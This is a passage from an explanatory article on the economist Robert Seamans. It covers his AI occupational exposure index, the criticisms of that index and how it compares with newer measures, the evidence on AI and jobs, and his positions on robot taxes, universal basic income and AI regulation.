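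The two versions are so similar because respondents linked all ten applications most strongly to cognitive abilities, so dropping nine of them leaves much the same division between mental and physical work. The authors reused judgments that respondents had made before ChatGPT existed, about an application defined as the ability to "model, predict, or mimic human language", and added no information about what ChatGPT could do.

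In 2024 Felten, Raj and Seamans published *Generative AI Requires Broad Labor Policy Considerations*, a short article in *Communications of the ACM* based on their second 2023 paper. They reported that exposure to generative AI was higher in occupations with higher pay, more required education and a greater need for creativity. It was also higher in occupations with larger shares of women and of white and Asian workers, and lower in those with larger shares of Black and Hispanic workers. The creativity result is partly built in, because they measured creativity by the weight of two O*NET abilities that are also among the 52 in the exposure score: originality and category flexibility (being able to group things in different ways).

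### Objections and replies

The most common criticism is that exposure does not separate substitution from augmentation. Felten and colleagues agree and say they designed it that way. In their 2023 paper, they explained that telemarketing would get the same score whether a language model suggested replies to a telemarketer during a call or a bot made the call instead. They argue that a neutral measure lets researchers study when each outcome occurs, which they still called an unanswered question in the 2024 article. Seamans told Singh that professors' high ranking "does not imply that such jobs will disappear" and that the index identifies the jobs likely to change most.

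The outcome also depends on what customers want. In *The AI Disclosure Penalty*, a later study with the management scholar Justin Berg, Raj and Seamans found that people persistently value creative writing less when told that AI produced it. Writers may therefore have some protection from replacement that the exposure score doesn't measure, at least when readers know who wrote the text.

A second group of objections concerns the relatedness table. It predates current models, and its ten applications do not include, for example, writing computer code. It also gives each application equal weight, although image recognition and visual question answering overlap, and it leaves out what AI can do when several applications work together. The authors chose equal weights to avoid arbitrary decisions, and they said it would be infeasible to account for every interaction. They also describe the method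 as easy to update, which is true of the weights and the O*NET data, but updating the table would require a new survey.

Each occupation also gets a single score, though people with the same job title do different work. In his 2024 talk, Seamans said he expected "lots of within-occupation heterogeneity". He also said that less experienced workers had gained more from AI in recent experiments.

A job may be highly exposed even if nobody in it uses AI. Companies may find AI too expensive or unreliable, or may not know how to fit it into their work. Seamans and his co-authors thought researchers could use the score to compare companies with similar exposure and ask why some adopt AI and others do not. In 2024 they also urged the government to collect more data on how companies use generative AI.

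### Comparisons with newer measures

Many newer measures rate tasks rather than abilities. For one widely used dataset, created mostly by OpenAI researchers, people and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time needed for a task. An older alternative, by the economist Michael Webb, compares the wording of AI patents with descriptions of occupations' tasks.

These approaches can give quite different rankings. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's measure and AIOE, so each accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Schaal also had three AI models rate about 19,000 tasks on features such as how much training data exists for them. The resulting index correlated at 0.72 with the OpenAI ratings. The two use similar methods, so their agreement does not show that either predicts what happens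 to jobs.

Schaal describes the relationship between the new index and AIOE as negative. The figure in the main results, −0.031, is a regression coefficient, not a correlation. It measures how the new index changes with AIOE when eight other measures, including the OpenAI ratings, are held constant. Because some of those measures overlap with AIOE, the coefficient does not show how closely the two rankings agree.

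Some disagreement is expected because the measures cover different technologies. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, uses AIOE and the OpenAI ratings in separate analyses and warns that putting them on the same scale does not make them equivalent in "technological scope", since AIOE also covers images, games and music. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) introduces a robot-exposure score for 332 occupations that has a correlation of 0.79 with Webb's robot measure but correlates negatively with measures of exposure to language models. Physical jobs that rank low on AIOE may therefore still be highly exposed to automation by robots.

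Researchers can now also compare potential exposure with how people use AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) tested the OpenAI ratings against a measure of observed exposure from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Across 756 occupations the correlation was 0.640, so the ratings accounted for about 41% of the variation. The study's best new ratings, produced by giving the rating model more context and calibrating its answers, had a correlation of 0.686.

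Even these figures may be too high. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Anthropic's measure combines records of Claude use with the OpenAI ratings, so some of the agreement may come from this overlap. Claude's users are also only some of the people who use AI at work. The result applies to the OpenAI ratings, not to AIOE, which is based on a survey that asked about abilities instead of tasks and was run before ChatGPT.

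## The NYU center and his public positions on AI, jobs and policy

After Seamans and his co-authors adapted their exposure score to language models in March 2023, he became a regular commentator on AI and jobs. NYU Stern's *Faculty in the News* lists more than two dozen interviews with him between that month and January 2026. He has also written columns and policy articles, many about taxes and regulation.

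### The Center for the Future of Management

Seamans has directed NYU Stern's Center for the Future of Management since 2020. The center studies major changes in business and what they mean for managers, and it lists three initiatives. Steven Altman directs the DHL Initiative on Globalization, which tracks how trade, capital, information and people move between countries. Frances Milliken, who has recently studied how employees react to remote work, directs the Future of Work and Organizations Initiative. The center names no separate director for the Strategic Management Initiative, which supports research on business strategy and presents it to a wider audience.

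The DHL initiative produces the center's regular publications, including the *DHL Global Connectedness Report* and the *DHL Trade Atlas*. The center's other activities are closer to Seamans's research. NYU Stern lists a 2023 conference on the economics of robots and a 2024 conference on regional disparities in AI adoption, a subject that resembles his work on robot hubs. The center also commented on the White House's AI Action Plan.

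Nikhil Dilip, who joined the center in 2025 as a pre-doctoral researcher, is working with Seamans on two AI papers. One is about patents, and the other is titled *Early Diffusion of Predictive AI Shows No Measurable Effects on U.S. Population Health*.

### Other posts, teaching and funding

Seamans has been a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2022. He edits its series on the economics and regulation of AI and emerging technologies. In 2026 he also became a visiting scholar at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies how AI is changing work and the economy. Much of what Seamans says about AI is consistent with the title of an interview that the group's director, Neil Thompson, gave to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*.

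At Stern he taught an MBA course on the strategic management of AI from 2019 to 2021, and since 2021 he has taught AI and risk management to master's students. He told Singh in November 2025 that he was trying new ways to assess students, because language models can now help write essays. He thinks essays were always a proxy for something else, such as critical thinking, and that teachers need other ways to measure it.

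His CV, which NYU Stern dates to February 2026, lists four sources of money for research on AI:

| Year | Source | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google.org, through the Tides Foundation | Economics of AI | $250,000 |
| 2024 | Smith Richardson Foundation | AI and the future of work | $400,000 |
| 2025 | Microsoft | AI in business schools | $80,000 |
| 2025–2026 | Microsoft | AI in career transitions | $82,500 |

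Microsoft and Google's charitable arm gave just over half of the total. Both companies sell AI and have an interest in what economists say about it. Nothing suggests that the money changed his conclusions, but readers of his optimistic forecasts should know about it.

Seamans shares the Smith Richardson grant with Callen Anthony, a Stern colleague who studies, among other things, how AI could keep young workers from learning the skills they need. He shares both Microsoft grants with Arun Sundararajan, another Stern professor, with whom he has written a chapter on what generative AI means for business schools.

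Seamans, James Bessen (an economist at Boston University) and Michael Impink (a former Stern doctoral student who went on to the French business school HEC) have studied companies that make AI products. In *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* (2022), they surveyed AI startups and found that those with their own proprietary training data were more likely to have raised venture capital. Investors may value the data, or well-run startups may be better at getting both data and funding.

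### How he expects AI to change work

Seamans and Jason Furman, his former chair at the CEA, published a review called *AI and the Economy* in 2019. They found that robot shipments, AI startups and patents had all risen sharply, and concluded that AI could raise productivity growth but might have mixed effects on workers, particularly in the short run. They also considered policies that Seamans later returned to, including a regulator for AI and a universal basic income.

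His position has since stayed much the same but become more detailed. He told Singh that he divides jobs into those that will disappear, those that don't exist yet and those that will change. The last group is the largest, and he thinks people discuss it too little because they concentrate on the first. He hopes companies will use AI mainly to augment workers. Replacing workers lets a company do the same work slightly more cheaply, which he doesn't expect to produce much growth, whereas new products might.

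He expects the balance to differ between industries. In education and healthcare he hopes for more personal teaching and treatment, although he said he had "no idea" how realistic hopes of curing diseases such as Alzheimer's were. In finance, insurance and real estate he expects "quite a bit of substitution", starting with entry-level jobs, because firms may need fewer analysts. This is more specific than the message of a September 2023 interview with him, headlined "Jobs Will Be Augmented, Not Replaced by AI".

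Seamans also gave Singh a rough forecast that AI will raise the rate of economic growth by at least 10%, in line with earlier general-purpose technologies. With a 10% increase, an economy growing at 2% a year would grow at 2.2%, and after ten years it would be about 2% larger than it would have been otherwise. He called predictions that AI would double growth "wildly optimistic".

Even the smaller gain might take five to ten years to reach the wider economy, he said, because companies need three to five years to reorganize around a new technology. He was already expecting a delay in October 2019, when he wrote a *Forbes* column titled *Will AI Stimulate The Cooling Economy? Not Any Time Soon*. But generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). If companies also reorganize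 faster, his timetable is too slow.

### What has happened to jobs since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence of harm to workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Seamans's co-author on the robot papers, and his Stanford colleagues Chandar and Chen. The paper uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, covering millions of workers up to September 2025. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9%.

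Some of that fall might have come from a bad few years at companies that employ many young programmers, so the three authors compared workers within the same firm and month. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations still fell 16% relative to that of young workers in the least exposed, while pay hardly changed. The paper also gives the employment estimate as 15 log points, a fall of about 14%.

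They also separated occupations where AI mostly automates tasks from those where it mostly helps workers do them, based on records of how people use the AI model Claude. Employment of young workers fell in the first group and grew in occupations where AI helped workers most. Seamans's distinction between substitution and augmentation therefore seems to matter in practice, but his exposure score deliberately leaves it out.

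Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. The within-firm comparison removes anything that affects all of a company's workers equally, but higher interest rates could still lead a company to stop hiring junior programmers while it keeps hiring receptionists. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors caution that causes other than AI may explain part of the pattern.

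Evidence on new graduates is also mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the majors most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *Class of 2026* that AI is probably not the main cause of the weak job market. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. That points to a general slowdown, but AI could also be making things worse for graduates.

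AI's effect on employment across the whole workforce is small or absent. An October 14, 2026 analysis by Yale University's Budget Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either. However, Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the government considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%.

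Economists at Goldman Sachs think the main job losses from AI are still to come. In November, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described their outlook for 2027. They noted that layoffs had stayed historically low and expected another year of little hiring and little firing, after which AI would displace more workers. A Goldman economist had estimated in October that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs to AI during the transition. He also found that most job losses from automation happen in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell in steps during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. If AI follows that pattern, low layoff figures from a healthy economy are a poor guide to how many jobs are at risk.

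So far the evidence fits Seamans's view that most jobs will change rather than vanish. His warning about entry-level work also looks well founded, although he was talking about finance and the clearest losses are in software and customer service. His three categories can hide entry-level losses, because an occupation may survive, and even grow, while employers stop hiring beginners.

In a November 2026 essay, Furman estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the CEA's analytical work, EconoTimes reports. The council had about 35 staff when he ran it. Furman thinks analysis and writing are easier to automate than meetings, testimony and persuasion, so a senior economist's job would change in much the way Seamans expects. There might also be fewer such jobs, though Furman was not proposing cuts. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where future senior leaders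 would come from if junior roles disappeared.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a much darker forecast in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Seamans's general reply to such forecasts is that people in AI laboratories see how fast the technology improves under controlled conditions and underestimate the obstacles outside the lab. He reminded Singh that Elon Musk had predicted in 2019 that fleets of driverless Teslas would be on the roads within a year.

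That is a good argument about timing, but it doesn't settle how far AI will eventually go. Earlier technologies left people plenty of tasks that machines couldn't do, and new jobs formed around those tasks. If AI could learn the new tasks as quickly as people do, the history of electricity and computers would be a poor guide. Amodei has since moved somewhat towards the view that people will concentrate on whatever AI can't do. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job".

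### Robot taxes and universal basic income

Seamans has opposed a tax on robots since at least March 2017, shortly after Bill Gates called for one. In *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed* (2017), he wrote that it would discourage investment and slow economic growth, and that it would reduce hiring and wage growth where robots help workers.

Seamans made his full case against a robot tax in *Tax not the robots*, published by Brookings in August 2021. He cited studies from Canada, France and Spain in which companies that bought robots added jobs, and concluded that a tax could slow the companies that were hiring.

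His second argument came from his attempt to define a robot for the Census Bureau. The bureau's definition includes robotic arms that weld or pack, but leaves out driverless forklifts. If a tax used that definition, a factory that bought an arm would pay it, but a warehouse that replaced its forklift drivers with driverless forklifts would not. A definition broad enough to include software might cover ordinary bookkeeping programs, and every industry would lobby for its own exemption.

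The argument about definitions is the stronger of the two. Seamans wrote that there was "no evidence that robots are directly substituting for human labor", but acknowledged in the same article that job losses at companies without robots sometimes outweighed the gains elsewhere. His 2026 finding that manufacturers adopt more robots when the minimum wage rises also suggests some buy robots to save on labor.

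He suggested other ways to help displaced workers. Governments could limit the non-compete agreements that stop people from moving to a rival employer, and could use data to match workers with better-paid jobs that need similar skills. In Florida, for example, bricklayers earned an average of $13.71 an hour and welders $23.91, although their skills are fairly similar. If the government did want a new tax, he preferred a broader one on capital, since companies paid about 5% in tax on software and equipment but more than 25% on labor. A broader tax would avoid having to define a robot, but it could also discourage investment, which was his first objection to a robot tax.

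He took those tax rates from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who are more sympathetic to taxing automation. They estimated that fully correcting the tax code's bias towards capital would raise employment by about 4%. If that proved impossible, they argued, a smaller reform could still raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96%, and an additional tax on automation would then be useful. They reason that some machines are barely more productive than the workers they replace, so society loses little if companies don't install them. Seamans doesn't answer this point in his article.

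In *Navigating the future of work*, Ahn (2024) proposed a tax on companies that use AI or robots capable of making decisions on their own. The tax would support displaced workers and make companies reconsider automation that brings little benefit. Tax officials would have to decide which software makes its own decisions, and that is probably harder than deciding what counts as a robot.

Seamans also opposes a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Mark Zuckerberg had argued that a financial cushion would let people try new ideas. Seamans responded in June 2017, in *Universal Basic Income is Not an Innovation Policy*, that a basic income might have other benefits but was a poor way to encourage new businesses. By 2025 he objected mainly to the cost, telling Singh that paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year.

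The arithmetic is right. At $12,000 a year each, $3 trillion would pay for 250 million adults, and the United States has somewhat more than that. But the $3 trillion is the cost before any savings. In the 2017 column, Seamans described a basic income as a replacement for existing safety-net programs, and ending those would offset part of the cost. Higher taxes could also recover the payments to people who don't need them.

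He was less accurate when he compared the cost with the cost of recent laws. He said President Trump's 2025 tax and spending act would cost roughly $1 trillion over ten years, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits. Even by that estimate, a basic income would cost about nine times as much per year, so his conclusion that Congress would never pass one doesn't depend on the mistake.

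Seamans said he had seen no convincing evidence that a basic income helps entrepreneurship. He pointed to Alaska, which pays residents a share of its oil wealth but isn't known for startups. However, Alaska usually pays only $1,000 to $2,000 a year, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a $12,000 payment. Seamans and Aaron Chatterji found that more people, especially Black workers, became self-employed when credit cards became easier to get. A lack of money seems to stop some people from starting businesses, but cheaper credit might solve this at much lower cost than a basic income. Seamans would rather improve existing programs, for example by expanding healthcare coverage for people who lose their jobs or increasing the Earned Income Tax Credit, which adds to the income of low-paid workers.

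### Regulation and better data

Seamans generally prefers light regulation of AI. When Singh asked which policies, "if any", should address AI's challenges, Seamans said he leaned toward the "if any" side and, if forced to choose, would not regulate. He worries that rules would slow innovation. But he also said that American companies must follow European rules to sell in Europe, and that the United States might sometimes do better to set standards first.

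In June 2023, Seamans wrote a *Forbes* column arguing that political ads should disclose their use of AI. Later that month, in *AI Regulation Is Coming To The U.S., Albeit Slowly*, he discussed a bipartisan bill to create a commission that would review the country's approach to AI regulation and recommend whether the country needed a new regulatory office.

That July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made safety promises to the White House. One was to let outsiders test their AI systems before release. In *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*, Seamans called some of the promises sensible but pointed out that nobody could enforce them. He also asked who would do the testing, whether the government would certify the testers and how they would decide that a product was safe.

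His concern about enforcement was reasonable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping the promises. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting their models from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, but outsiders have no way to check.

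Seamans has more consistently supported collecting data. In February 2021, he urged Congress to pay for a large Census Bureau survey of technology use across the economy, modeled on the robot questions he had helped to design. In 2025, he told Singh that he would advise the Trump administration to track AI in the same way. The bureau already asks firms whether they use AI, but he wants to know which establishments use it and what they use it for.

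Such data would help settle the argument over young workers. The Stanford study measures exposure by occupation, so it can't show whether the employers that cut back on young staff were the ones using AI. With a record of AI use at each site, researchers could compare a site's hiring before and after it adopted AI, as they have done with robots.

After a workshop in Washington in March 2025, Seamans and 16 co-authors wrote a white paper on helping workers adapt, *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (2025). That year he also signed an open letter with other economists urging the Department of Labor to prepare better for disruption from AI. NYU Stern noted press coverage of the letter in September.
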